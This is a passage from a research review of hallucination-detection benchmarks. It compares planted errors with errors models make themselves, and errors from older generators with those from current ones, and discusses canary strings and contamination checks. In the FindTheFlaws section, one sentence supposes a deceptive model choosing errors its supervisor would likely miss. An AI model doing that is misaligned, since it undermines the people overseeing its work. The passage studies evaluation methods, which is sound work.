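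Strange replacements can also distort the result. GPT-4o's accuracy was 49.8% when Lee and colleagues replaced science answers at random, and 77.1% when they used plausible replacements. One random swap answered a question about the best goalkeeper with the name of someone who was not a footballer. Part of the larger drop with random replacements may reflect how odd the references looked.

Rewording a source or a problem is simpler because the old label still applies. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared models on original and reworded maths problems and found little difference. The largest difference, four points for o1-mini, was no longer significant after a correction for testing 12 models.

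A small difference between a model's scores on original and reworded items is weak evidence that it has not seen the test. In the controlled MATH experiment, rewording erased the benefit of memorised problems, but Yang and colleagues found that training on reworded items greatly improved performance on the originals. The effect of rewording may depend on the model and on whether it saw one version of an item or many. Changing the facts in an item is a stronger check than rewording it.

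Wholly invented documents also prevent a detector from relying on background knowledge. If a builder writes a report about a fictional company, no model's training data will include the company's sales. But such documents take time to write and tend to lack the repetition, loose ends and small contradictions of real ones. If a language model writes them, its style may also make them easier for related detectors to process.

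### Marker strings depend on cooperation

Many builders put a unique random string, often called a canary, in every file of a dataset. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any files that contain it. A model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on some of these files.

The string takes almost no effort to add, but it protects only files that contain it, and only from developers who filter for it. A blog post that discusses ten test cases or a translated copy of the dataset probably won't include it. The original news articles don't contain it either, so a developer can remove the labelled dataset and still train on every source.

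### Running the detector without the source

Dataset builders can easily check any faithfulness test by running the detector on the same outputs without their sources and comparing the scores. Since the source determines the label, the detector should lose most of its accuracy. If it doesn't, it is relying on memory, general knowledge or surface cues (features of the wording that correlate with the label).

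Chundru and Biswas applied this check to their HaluEval classifier:

| Task | F1 with the source | F1 without the source |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the classifier compares outputs with their sources instead of exploiting surface patterns. That is plausible for summaries, but the source made almost no difference for question answering. A high score on that task is therefore little evidence that a detector can check an answer against a text.

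F1 also makes the drop in the summary score look smaller than it is. Half of the cases contain an error, so a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, only slightly below the classifier's 0.73. Balanced accuracy would be easier to interpret.

A trained classifier may also do badly without a source because it has never seen such an input. Training a second classifier on outputs alone would show more clearly how well errors can be detected from the wording. The prompt for a model judge should ask for a best guess, since the judge may otherwise reply that it can't tell.

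Another option is to give the detector the wrong article. It should then flag nearly every specific claim as unsupported. If it passes the true claims, it is probably relying on its training data.

Comparing old and new sources helps to separate memory from the other explanations. Suppose a detector has these balanced accuracies:

| | Sources from before its cutoff | Sources from after its cutoff |
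|---|---|---|
| With the source | 85% | 80% |
| Without the source | 72% | 60% |

The detector can't remember the new sources, so the ten points above guessing in the last cell must come from surface cues or general knowledge. The extra 12 points on old sources suggest that it remembers them. But memory seems to add only about five points to the normal score (the difference in the first row), because a detector that has the source can check many claims it would otherwise have to recall.

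The five-point difference would have a margin of error of about seven points either way with 200 cases in each group, and about three with 1,000. The old and new cases also need similar topics, lengths and kinds of error, which is hard to arrange, as the code study shows.

The generator can also distort the comparison if its training data included the old sources but not the new ones. Builders can avoid this by choosing a generator whose training cutoff is earlier than both groups of sources, and a detector whose cutoff falls between them. Then only the detector could have been trained on the old sources. The drawback is that an older generator's errors may differ from those of current models.

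## Do planted errors test the same skill as errors that models make by themselves?

Planted errors only partly test the same skill as errors that models make by themselves. A classifier trained on planted errors can score over 90% on other planted errors of the same kind and still do little better than guessing on models' own errors. The gap may be smaller for detectors that weren't trained on planted errors, such as model judges, but few experiments have measured it cleanly. Planted errors are still useful because whoever plants an error knows where it is, and some are very hard to find.

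### Three ways an error can get into a dataset

Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by the origin of their errors. A natural error is one that a model makes while doing an ordinary task. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, give the example of a news summary that placed two boys from Delaware "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands". The boys were in hospital after a trip to the islands, and the model had combined the two facts. The errors in RAGTruth, FaithBench and TRIVIA+ are all natural.

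An elicited error is also the model's own, but the dataset's builders have made it more likely. For the PsiloQA dataset, the builders asked questions that depend on a particular text without providing it, so the model had to answer from memory or make something up.

A planted error is one that somebody put in on purpose. For example, a program can replace "iPad" with "iPhone" in the sentence "Apple has been accused of misleading customers over its new iPad". Belikova and Rykov call elicited errors "semi-natural" and planted ones "synthetic", and many papers call natural errors "organic".

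Some methods fall between these groups. Goyal and Durrett tested one in which a model writes many paraphrases of a correct summary and the builders keep the one it ranks tenth. The builders assume that any new information in that paraphrase is wrong. They don't choose the error or check that there is one.

### How to plant an error

The easiest way to plant errors is to have a program edit sentences by fixed rules. Goyal and Durrett used rules that Kryściński and colleagues published in 2020, which swap names, numbers or pronouns, insert "not", or add noise such as a repeated word. The program produces correct variants by translating a sentence into another language and back. It can create tens of thousands of cases and record which words changed, but some of the errors are ones that models rarely make, such as the repeated word in "Apple has has been accused".

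The second method is to prompt a model to make an error. HaluEval used GPT-3.5 to write wrong answers to questions about a supplied text, then filtered the results. A prompted model can produce more varied errors than a rule can, but the errors aren't always convincing. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports that models prompted this way in early experiments often announced the mistake or made an implausible one.

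Experts can also write the errors themselves or revise ones that a model suggests. This takes the most work, but it lets them choose mistakes that a competent person might make.

### HaluEval compared with natural errors

Chen and colleagues ran the same kinds of detector on HaluEval's planted errors and on two sets of natural ones. Each cell shows the F1 they reported, followed by the balanced accuracy calculated from their other figures.

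| Detector | HaluEval (planted) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.996 / 99.6% | 0.671 / 81% | 0.663 / 74% |
| Model judge | 0.825 / 82% | 0.617 / 83% | 0.694 / 77% |
| Consistency check using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 / 87% | 0.346 / 59% | 0.675 / 75% |

The trained classifier's F1 is almost perfect on HaluEval but much lower on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. Part of the gap comes from the base rate, which is 50% in HaluEval, about 35% in TRIVIA+ and about 18% in the RAGTruth test cases. With the same recall and false-alarm rate but a base rate of 50%, the classifier's F1 would be about 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.75 on TRIVIA+, still more than 0.2 below its F1 on HaluEval.

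The model judge's balanced accuracy, by contrast, is about the same on HaluEval as on RAGTruth. If HaluEval's errors were just more blatant, they should have been easier for the judge to detect too. The classifier had trained on examples from each dataset, so it could learn any feature that distinguishes HaluEval's wrong answers from its correct ones, even one unrelated to being wrong.

However, the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to planting alone, because the datasets also differ in other ways. HaluEval's sources average 344 characters, compared with about 1,300 in RAGTruth and 9,300 in TRIVIA+. One model wrote HaluEval's wrong answers, while several models made the natural errors. HaluEval is also about six times the size of TRIVIA+, so the classifier probably had more to learn from. Annotators' mistakes also lower the scores on natural errors.

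### Surface cues

Planting creates surface cues when the wrong and correct outputs come from different writers. If people wrote the correct answers as short phrases and a model wrote the wrong ones as full sentences, a classifier could separate them by length and style without using the source. Something like this probably happens in HaluEval, because a classifier that Chundru and Biswas trained on its question-answering cases scored almost as well without the source as with it.

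*Lost in Speech* (2026), a study of false news in several languages, tested whether classifiers were using a model's writing style as a cue that an article was false. In its planted data, people had written all the true articles and a model had written all the false ones. The researchers had another model rewrite 290 true articles without changing any facts. A classifier called ReMBERT flagged 35% of the true articles as false in their original form and 100% of the rewrites. A second classifier, mDeBERTa, flagged 59% of the rewrites and 89% of the planted falsehoods, so it had learned something about the content as well as the style.

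Both classifiers nevertheless did about as well on real-world cases as on planted ones. People wrote the real-world falsehoods, however, so this result is limited evidence of how well the classifiers would detect a language model's mistakes.

*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a similar success with peer reviews of scientific papers. After training only on planted errors, a detector caught all 20 errors that annotators had found in 1,161 real reviews. Its false-alarm rate was 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags were correct. Because the test included only 20 errors, the detector's true recall could be as low as about 85%. The result still shows that training on planted errors can carry over to real ones, at least for the kinds of error that annotators notice.

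Builders can remove much of the cue by producing wrong and correct outputs in the same way. If a model rewrites some paragraphs to add errors, it should also rewrite others without adding any. Hossain and colleagues used this method for SciHallu. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) describes a related method that matches the style of planted errors to that of correct text. The resulting errors resembled correct outputs more closely than HaluEval's do, and models prompted to act as judges scored only slightly above chance on them.

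*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends checking whether a cue remains by comparing each detector with a naive classifier that uses simple features of the training set. It also recommends training or tuning on one dataset and testing on another. If a classifier that uses only word counts and sentence length does almost as well as the detector, the test set is measuring style.

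### The wrong kinds of error

A planted set can also mislead because its errors are of different types from natural ones. Goyal and Durrett examined this for two collections of news summaries, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. They sorted natural errors by hand and compared them with errors from the editing rules and from the tenth-ranked paraphrases. The reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail stay close to the wording of the article, while XSum's one-sentence summaries rephrase it much more freely.

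The natural errors differed even between the two collections. On XSum, 60% of the errors by a summariser called BART added information that was not in the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, summarisers more often misreported events while shortening or joining sentences, as with the boys from Delaware. The editing rules produced hardly any errors about events, apart from swapped pronouns.

Classifiers trained on the planted errors were right over 90% of the time on new planted errors for CNN/Daily Mail. On natural errors they had these balanced accuracies:

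| Training data | Natural errors, CNN/Daily Mail | Natural errors, XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Editing rules | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Tenth-ranked paraphrases | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | 56% at best | 66–79% |

Anyone who chose a detector for XSum by its results on planted errors would have picked one that performed close to chance. But natural errors are not automatically better. In the last row, training on natural errors from XSum gave worse results on CNN/Daily Mail than training on planted errors made from CNN/Daily Mail summaries. In these results, an error's origin matters less than whether it resembles the errors the detector will have to find.

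### The right kind of error in the wrong place

Wu and colleagues show that planting the same kinds of error that models make may not be enough. They wanted small language models to notice and correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. They first studied the mistakes such models make, then wrote a program to plant similar ones in correct solutions. The program inserted one to four errors in a fifth of the training solutions, each followed by a one-sentence admission of the mistake and then the correct step.

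For multiplication, the planted errors closely matched the real ones. The team took 100 real errors from each of three models and had the program generate 10,000 errors at the same step. At least 95% of the real errors appeared digit for digit among the generated ones.

The team then cut off solutions just after the first error and had the trained model continue them. Some of these errors were planted, and others came from an otherwise identical model trained only on correct solutions. The table shows how often the model continuing the solutions recognised the error.

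| Model and task | Planted errors | Models' own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Recognising an error was also easier than fixing it. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of its twin's.

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context. A program plants errors at random steps, but a model makes them at steps it finds difficult, and a detector with the same weakness is likely to accept them. Suppose a set of solutions has 900 easy steps and 100 hard ones, and a detector catches 95% of errors on easy steps and 30% on hard ones. If a program plants errors evenly across the steps, the detector catches about 89% of them. If the model that writes the solutions errs on 1% of the easy steps and 30% of the hard ones, the detector catches 45% of its errors, even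 if each one looks just like a planted error.

These were toy tasks, and the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each model checked the work of a near copy of itself. Different steps may be hard for a detector built on an unrelated model, so its recall would probably fall less. But the experiment gives builders a reason to plant errors where generators go wrong, which they can find by first looking at a few dozen natural errors.

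### Labels that nobody checked

Planting errors does not remove the need for annotators, because the builder cannot be sure which outputs are wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that a model told to make an error may write something correct, and that the supposedly correct outputs may contain natural errors.

XSum is an extreme case of the second problem. The planting rules treat its reference summaries as correct, but Goyal and Durrett cite an earlier finding that about 75% of them contain unsupported or wrong information. A classifier trained on such data learns to accept additions it should flag.

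In a milder case, 100 outputs are labelled "error" and 100 are labelled "correct", but 10 of the attempts to plant an error failed and five of the "correct" outputs contain a natural error. A perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of 92.5% on this set. A classifier that scores 99% must have learned to recognise the planting process, because skill at finding errors can't produce that score. Near-perfect results on an unchecked planted set are therefore a warning sign.

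People can check a sample to see how serious the problem is. This takes much less work than labelling natural outputs, because the checkers know which passage changed and only have to decide whether the change made it wrong. They still have to read the "correct" outputs in full.

### Reasons to plant errors anyway

*On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) argues that companies building a particular application may find too few natural errors to fill a test set, because a well-designed system may rarely make them, even early in development. The paper compares planting errors to the usual practice of writing test cases for software. It accepts that natural errors are more valuable where they are available.

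Planting errors also lets the builder control what each case contains. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested which of six layouts for a model's reasoning helps people find errors. Natural errors would have differed between the layouts, so they planted one error in each of 42 otherwise correct solutions and checked every one by hand. They could then tell whether a participant had found the error or was only suspicious in general.

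The same control lets builders include rare but dangerous errors. If a model states a dose ten times too high once in 50,000 clinical summaries, nobody will collect 100 natural examples, but a pharmacist could write 100 in a few days.

With long sources, planting a contradiction also avoids the search for evidence that makes natural errors so expensive to label.

### FLAWS: planted errors that models rarely find

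*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in whole scientific papers to test whether detectors could find them. It started with 623 papers that a machine learning conference had accepted in 2025. Because these papers had passed peer review, they were less likely to already contain serious errors, which a detector would get no credit for finding.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each listed a paper's main claims, then altered one or more passages to undermine each claim. They were instructed to write a conceptual flaw that fitted its surroundings and that a reader could detect from the paper alone. A fresh copy of the same model removed changes that were invalid or too obvious, then searched each altered paper for errors. The team discarded every error that this copy found. After all the steps, 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors and 32% of Gemini's 4,025 remained. Keeping one error per paper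 from each model left 713 cases.

The detectors had to return up to ten passages in order of importance, and a case counted as solved if any of them matched the error. GPT-5 did best, solving 39.1% of cases. When only the first passage counted, the five models scored between 5% and 9%. Planted errors can be much harder to detect than HaluEval's, but the figures depend on how many easy cases the team discarded, so we can't use them to predict how often GPT-5 would find an error that a scientist made by accident.

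Discarding errors that a model can find raises the share of failed plantings in the dataset, because a model can't find an error that isn't there. Xi and colleagues had people check 59 errors planted by each model, and 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's were judged valid. Most of the failures restated an assumption or drew attention to a limitation that the paper already had.

Every paper in FLAWS contains a planted error, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often detectors raise false alarms. GPT-5 typically returned nine passages per paper, and at least some of those must have been sound. Running the detectors on the original papers too would show how often they raise the same objections without the planted errors.

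### FindTheFlaws: noticing an error and explaining it

A detector that relies on style can flag an output without identifying what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by scoring two tasks. The detector classifies a long solution as correct or flawed, then has to identify the error. Another model compares the detector's explanation with an expert's.

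The collection covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with some questions on law. Its errors come from several sources. In the medical exam questions, models made the errors by themselves, on questions chosen adversarially. For the science questions (GPQA Diamond Plus), experts wrote the flawed solutions. In other parts, models introduced flaws on request, and experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote them.

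The table shows the best model's result in four parts of the collection. F1 here measures how well a detector recognises correct solutions.

| Part | Correct or flawed, F1: best model | Human experts | Identifying the error: best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Science questions | 0.80 | – | 69% | – |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
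| Flawed arguments about code that reach the right verdict | – | – | 40% | 26% |

The ability to tell flawed solutions from correct ones and the ability to identify the error don't always go together. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling which solutions were flawed, but worse at identifying the error. A test that asked only whether each solution was correct would have missed this difference.

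One clinician working alone is evidently a weak baseline for this task. The expert F1 of 0.55 on the medical exam questions comes from a single clinician, while several clinicians together had decided the correct labels. Calling every solution correct would have given an F1 of 0.44, not far below the clinician's score. For surgery, where the baseline is a majority vote of three clinicians, experts and models were about equal.

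The science questions had no human baseline, so Recchia and colleagues instead gave the model o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. It matched the experts 79% of the time, 10 percentage points more than the best model that saw only the flawed solution. This suggests that the detectors missed some errors that are clear once the correct solution is available, and that up to a fifth of the cases leave room for disagreement about where the first error is.

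The last row of the table, which covers arguments that correctly state whether a program works but give wrong reasons, is the hardest for both people and models. Most datasets of planted errors contain few such arguments, because builders usually plant errors that change the conclusion.

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that introducing flaws on purpose is partly artificial. The mix of errors may differ from what a deceptive model, or one trained to win debates, would produce. This matters because they aim to test ways of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. An expert who writes a typical student mistake is not imitating a deceptive model, which would choose errors that its supervisor is likely to miss.

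### Clean, planted and natural cases side by side

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses both planted errors and errors that models make by themselves. It studies models that turn a description of a planning problem into equations and program code. A typical error is to translate "exactly two" as "at most two", which can go unnoticed because the program still runs and may give the right answer.

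The team built three sets from the same 484 problems. The first contains a correct solution to each problem, checked by experts. The second contains 1,266 versions of these solutions, each with one planted error. The third contains 6,292 solutions by 13 models, which experts labelled by hand. The team compared a single model judge with OptArgus, a system in which several specialised copies of a model check different parts of a solution.

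| Set | Measure | Single judge | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct solutions passed without a flag | 48% | 85% |
| Planted | First finding in the right broad category | 72% | 77% |
| Planted | First finding names the exact type of error | 34% | 40% |
| Natural | F1 for detecting whether there is an error | 0.52 | 0.62 |

OptArgus did better on all three sets, so the two detectors rank the same on planted and natural errors. With only two detectors, this agreement could easily be chance. The planted and natural scores can't be compared directly, because the planted cases measure whether a detector names a known error correctly, while the natural cases measure whether it notices an error at all.

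The design is valuable because of what each set adds. The two systems look similar on the planted cases alone, but on the clean cases, the single judge finds fault with more than half of the correct solutions, which would make it very tiresome to use. The natural cases show which errors are common. Experts found problems with the definition of variables in 1,126 solutions but with the stated goal in only 92. The planted set includes more cases of the rare types than a natural sample of the same size would.

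### When a planted set is enough

A set of planted errors is adequate for testing whether a detector can catch a specified error at all. If a detector misses a changed date in a 20,000-word report, its users should know that, even if generators seldom change dates. A planted set also works well for checking that a new version of a detector hasn't lost an ability the old one had. It is a poor basis for estimating how many errors a detector will catch in use, and for comparing a classifier trained on planted errors with a detector that wasn't.

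To find out whether planted errors test the same skill as natural ones, builders need natural errors from the same task. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) was an early source of such data, and labelled natural and planted errors in more than 15,000 outputs across the same three tasks. The cleanest design would start with one generator's outputs for one set of sources. People would label the outputs, and the builders would then plant errors in some of the correct ones. If a model plants the errors, it should also make harmless edits to other correct outputs. Both kinds of error would then share the same sources, generator and most of the wording, and detectors could use one threshold throughout.

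Builders can then compare a detector's recall on planted and natural errors, after allowing for the mix of error types. Suppose a detector catches 90% of planted number swaps and 50% of planted unsupported claims. If the planted set has equal numbers of both, its recall is 70%. If a fifth of the natural errors are wrong numbers and the rest are unsupported claims, its expected recall on them is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%, or 58%. A measured recall near 58% would suggest that planted errors are about as hard as natural ones of the same type, and the builders could correct for the mix. A recall of 35% would mean that something else makes the natural errors harder, such as where they occur.

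A planted set can still rank detectors correctly if each detector's recall differs by the same amount between planted and natural errors. For example, two detectors with a recall of 85% and 75% on planted errors might have 60% and 50% on natural ones. The order is most likely to change between detectors of different types, so the comparison should include at least one trained classifier and one model judge.

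Builders of datasets with long sources may only have the resources to compare planted and natural errors on short ones. They could then use planted errors for the long documents, assuming that the gap between planted and natural errors doesn't grow with length. A few dozen natural errors from long documents would provide a rough check on that assumption and show what kinds of error to plant.

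## Do errors from older or weaker models stand in for those of current ones?

Errors from older or weaker models are a poor substitute for those of current ones. Detectors usually catch more of them, so a test built on them tends to overstate how well a detector will do on current outputs. It can also rank detectors in the wrong order. Dataset builders still use such errors because strong models make so few errors that collecting them can take 25 times as much labour.

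### AggreFact: nine datasets sorted by the age of the generator

The clearest early evidence comes from AggreFact, in which Tang and colleagues combined nine labelled datasets of news summaries and sorted the summaries into three groups by the model that generated them. The oldest group comes mostly from models that predate the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The middle group comes from early Transformers such as GPT-2, and the newest from BART, PEGASUS and T5, then the best summarisers available. The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy in percent.

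| Detector | CNN/DM: oldest | Middle | Newest | XSum: oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | – | – | 73.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
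| ChatGPT, reasoning first | 66.7 | 60.4 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
| ChatGPT, score from 0 to 100 | 71.0 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT, one to five stars | 71.2 | 65.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 70.6 | 57.7 |

On the CNN/Daily Mail articles, all nine detectors did worse on summaries from the newest models than on those from the oldest. The average drop was 13 points for all nine and about 10 points for the five that don't use ChatGPT. Tang and colleagues attribute this to obvious errors in the old summaries, such as repetition, which newer models rarely make.

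Badly chosen thresholds are unlikely to explain the drop. Each group had its own threshold, and the two ChatGPT versions that answer yes or no, and so need no threshold, also got worse.

A more serious worry is that the groups contain different datasets, labelled by different people. Three of the CNN/DM datasets include summaries from both the oldest and the newest generators, so the comparison can be repeated within each one. In FRANK and SummEval, the average drop for the five detectors without ChatGPT is again about 10 points. In Polytope it is about 28 points, but only 34 of its test summaries come from the newest generators. So differences between the datasets' annotators can't be the main cause of the drop.

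The detectors' ranking also changed. QAFactEval, which turns a summary into questions and checks the answers against the article, ranked first on the oldest CNN/DM summaries and fifth on the newest. QuestEval, which also uses questions, rose from last to third.

None of this showed in the pooled scores because the oldest generators supplied 2,166 of the 3,100 CNN/DM test cases and the newest only 559. Weighted by the number of cases, QAFactEval averages about 76% and QuestEval about 65%. Anyone choosing by these averages would pick QAFactEval for its 11-point lead, although it was two points worse on summaries from the newest generators, which mattered most at the time.

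On XSum, six of the eight detectors with scores for both the oldest and newest groups did better on the newest, and two did worse. Most had done poorly on the old XSum summaries, so their accuracy had less room to fall. This comparison is also weaker than the one on CNN/DM. The old XSum summaries all come from one dataset and the newest from four others, so any effect of the generator can't be separated from differences in labelling.

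### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

BART and T5 are now old themselves. More recent experiments compare generators by strength instead of age, and they point the same way.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-controlled study. Fifteen models answered maths, general knowledge and reasoning questions with known answers, and each then judged the answers of all fifteen. A strong generator might err only on the hardest questions, which would make its errors look harder to detect. To limit this effect, the study measured recall only on questions that every generator had got wrong at least once.

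In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models belong to the same family and may share weaknesses, but nearly all the judges showed the same trend. They accepted most correct solutions regardless of which model generated them, so the strength of the generator mainly affected how many errors they missed.

Solutions from weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made them easy for a judge to reject. Strong generators tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues had a model check the solutions for surface errors such as contradictions, and it found fewer in those from stronger generators.

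The stronger judge, GPT-4o, caught considerably more of the weak generators' errors than the weaker one, Qwen2.5-7B, but the difference was smaller with strong generators. A test built on a weak generator could therefore lead a company to pay for a more expensive detector that adds little on the outputs the company needs to check.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger drop on a benchmark of maths solutions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent competition problems, and mathematicians labelled every step of the 200 solutions that the team kept. The team compared detectors' scores on these solutions with their scores on ProcessBench, an older test of finding the first wrong step. Both scores are the harmonic mean of a detector's accuracy on correct solutions and on flawed ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench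 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker detectors failed because they marked nearly every step as correct.

Stronger generators explain only part of this gap. The problems are harder, most of them require proofs, and the graders counted a step as wrong if it lacked a proper justification. ProcessBench also uses older problems, whose answers a detector may have memorised.

Comparing generators within the new benchmark avoids some of these differences. Pandit and colleagues used the same three models as generators and detectors, and Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three to catch. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest generator, with four fully correct solutions out of 72. Some of its errors were probably on problems that the other two solved, so this comparison is less controlled than the one by Zhou and colleagues.

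### The kinds of error change too

The experts who labelled the natural cases for OptArgus, the system that checks mathematical models of planning problems, applied the same rules to the outputs of 13 language models on the same 484 problems. Li and colleagues report that the share of outputs with an error ranged from 15% for Kimi-K2.5 to 87% for Qwen3-4b, which has only 4 billion parameters. In 82% of Qwen3-4b's outputs, the program code did not match the equations it was meant to implement. DeepSeek-v3.2 made no errors of this kind, and its most common errors were in how it defined variables.

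Qwen3-4b made 397 of the 675 code errors in the dataset, so a detector's pooled score for that category mostly measures how well it catches one small model's mistakes.

Summaries show a similar but less certain difference. In the first version of FaithBench, Bao and colleagues found clear, unwanted errors in 44% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries and 49% of those from the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a benign addition, which common knowledge or logic supports, was the worst problem in only 8% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries and 21% of Claude's. The difference may be between companies rather than generations, and the figures come from cases chosen because detectors disagreed on them. Still, a detector that rejects every addition would treat the two models' summaries quite differently.

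### Old outputs in current benchmarks

Several of the 2026 studies described earlier still test detectors on RAGTruth, whose outputs come from 2023 models. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected one answer from each of six models for each of 2,965 inputs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a third of the answers but only 807 of the 7,664 that contain an error. Mistral-7B and three Llama 2 models wrote nearly 90% of the answers with errors.

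Niu and colleagues also found that detectors caught evident errors more often than subtle ones. If newer generators make fewer evident errors, as the maths results suggest, a detector's recall on RAGTruth will overstate its recall on their output.

SHAM-Bench, published in October 2026, contains even older material. Huang and Lane took 2,474 of its 6,461 cases from a 2021 dataset of summaries and translations by models that predate large language models. They list this as a limitation because the older models' errors differ significantly from those of modern models. Another 2,675 cases come from RAGTruth, so the two sources supply about 80% of the benchmark.

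The benchmark also shows how newer detectors do on summaries of different ages. These are F1 scores for marking the right sentences:

| Detector | 2021 dataset | RAGTruth (2023 models) | FaithBench (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as a model judge | 0.885 | 0.569 | 0.493 |
| MiniCheck | 0.875 | 0.730 | 0.378 |
| Classifier trained on PsiloQA | 0.906 | 0.092 | 0.389 |

Detectors score much lower on text from newer generators, but this may partly reflect how common errors are in each dataset. People found errors in 91% of the summaries from the 2021 dataset, nearly all of which are a single sentence. A detector that flagged every summary would score at least about 0.91, more than any of the seven detectors tested. The PsiloQA classifier flags almost everything, which gives it the highest score on the 2021 summaries and the lowest on RAGTruth, where errors are rare.

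These figures therefore can't show how much harder recent errors are to detect. Balanced accuracy would have allowed a fairer comparison, though FaithBench would still look especially hard because its builders left out the easy cases.

### Why builders still use weaker generators

The main reason is the time it takes to find errors. If a share *b* of a generator's outputs contain an error, people have to check about *E*/*b* outputs to collect *E* errors. The table shows how much work it takes to find 200 errors if checking each output takes six minutes, as for short sources, or 23 minutes, as estimated earlier for 20,000-word sources with ten outputs each.

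| Share of outputs with an error | Outputs to check | Hours, short sources | Hours, 20,000-word sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10,000 | 1,000 | about 3,800 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 200 | about 770 |
| 50% | 400 | 40 | about 150 |

If 2% of 10,000 outputs contain errors, annotators spend nearly all their time confirming that the other 9,800 are correct. A few hundred correct outputs would be enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, so most of that work adds little to the test.

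Li and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro out of the OptArgus dataset because the 484 problems were relatively easy for such models and would have produced too few errors. At a 2% error rate, for example, each model would have contributed about ten errors. The team expects these models to fail on harder planning problems, but experts would need much longer to label the results. Labeling the 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours each.

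Labels may also be less reliable when the generator is strong. In ReaLMistake, experts judged GPT-4's outputs less accurately than Llama 2's. With a weaker generator, dataset builders find more errors per hour and probably get more reliable labels, but the errors are less like those of the model they care about.

A small sample from a current model can show whether errors from a weaker model are a misleading substitute. Suppose a detector catches 68% of 200 errors from a weak generator. With another 40 hours of work on short sources, builders could check 400 outputs from a strong generator with a 2% error rate and expect to find eight errors. If the detector's recall were the same on both generators, it would be expected to catch five or six of the eight, and it would catch two or fewer less than 2% of the time. Catching so few would therefore be a clear warning that the detector does worse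 on the strong generator's errors, though eight errors are far too few to estimate its recall precisely.

### Reporting scores by generator and date

The easiest fix is to publish a separate score for each generator, along with its version and the date of the outputs. This requires no new labels, and readers can ignore generators they don't use. Separate scores would have immediately shown QAFactEval's weakness on newer CNN/DM summaries.

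However, the separate groups can become too small to be useful. On Polytope's 34 newest summaries, for example, QuestEval had a balanced accuracy of 18% and SummaC-ZS had 97%, although the two scored almost the same on the newest CNN/DM summaries as a whole. Builders should therefore report the number of wrong and correct outputs next to each score, and combine similar generators when those numbers are very small.

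### Reweighting by error type

If old and new generators make different kinds of error, builders can adjust a detector's recall to the new mix:

expected recall = sum over error types of (share of that type in the new outputs × recall on that type)

Two models in the OptArgus data have different mixes of errors. Experts assigned 544 error labels to Qwen3-4b's outputs, 397 of them for code that didn't match the equations. They assigned 91 to DeepSeek-v3.2's outputs, none of them for this mismatch. Suppose a detector catches 90% of such mismatches and 50% of all other errors. Its recall would be (397 × 90% + 147 × 50%) / 544, or 79%, on Qwen3-4b's errors and 50% on DeepSeek-v3.2's.

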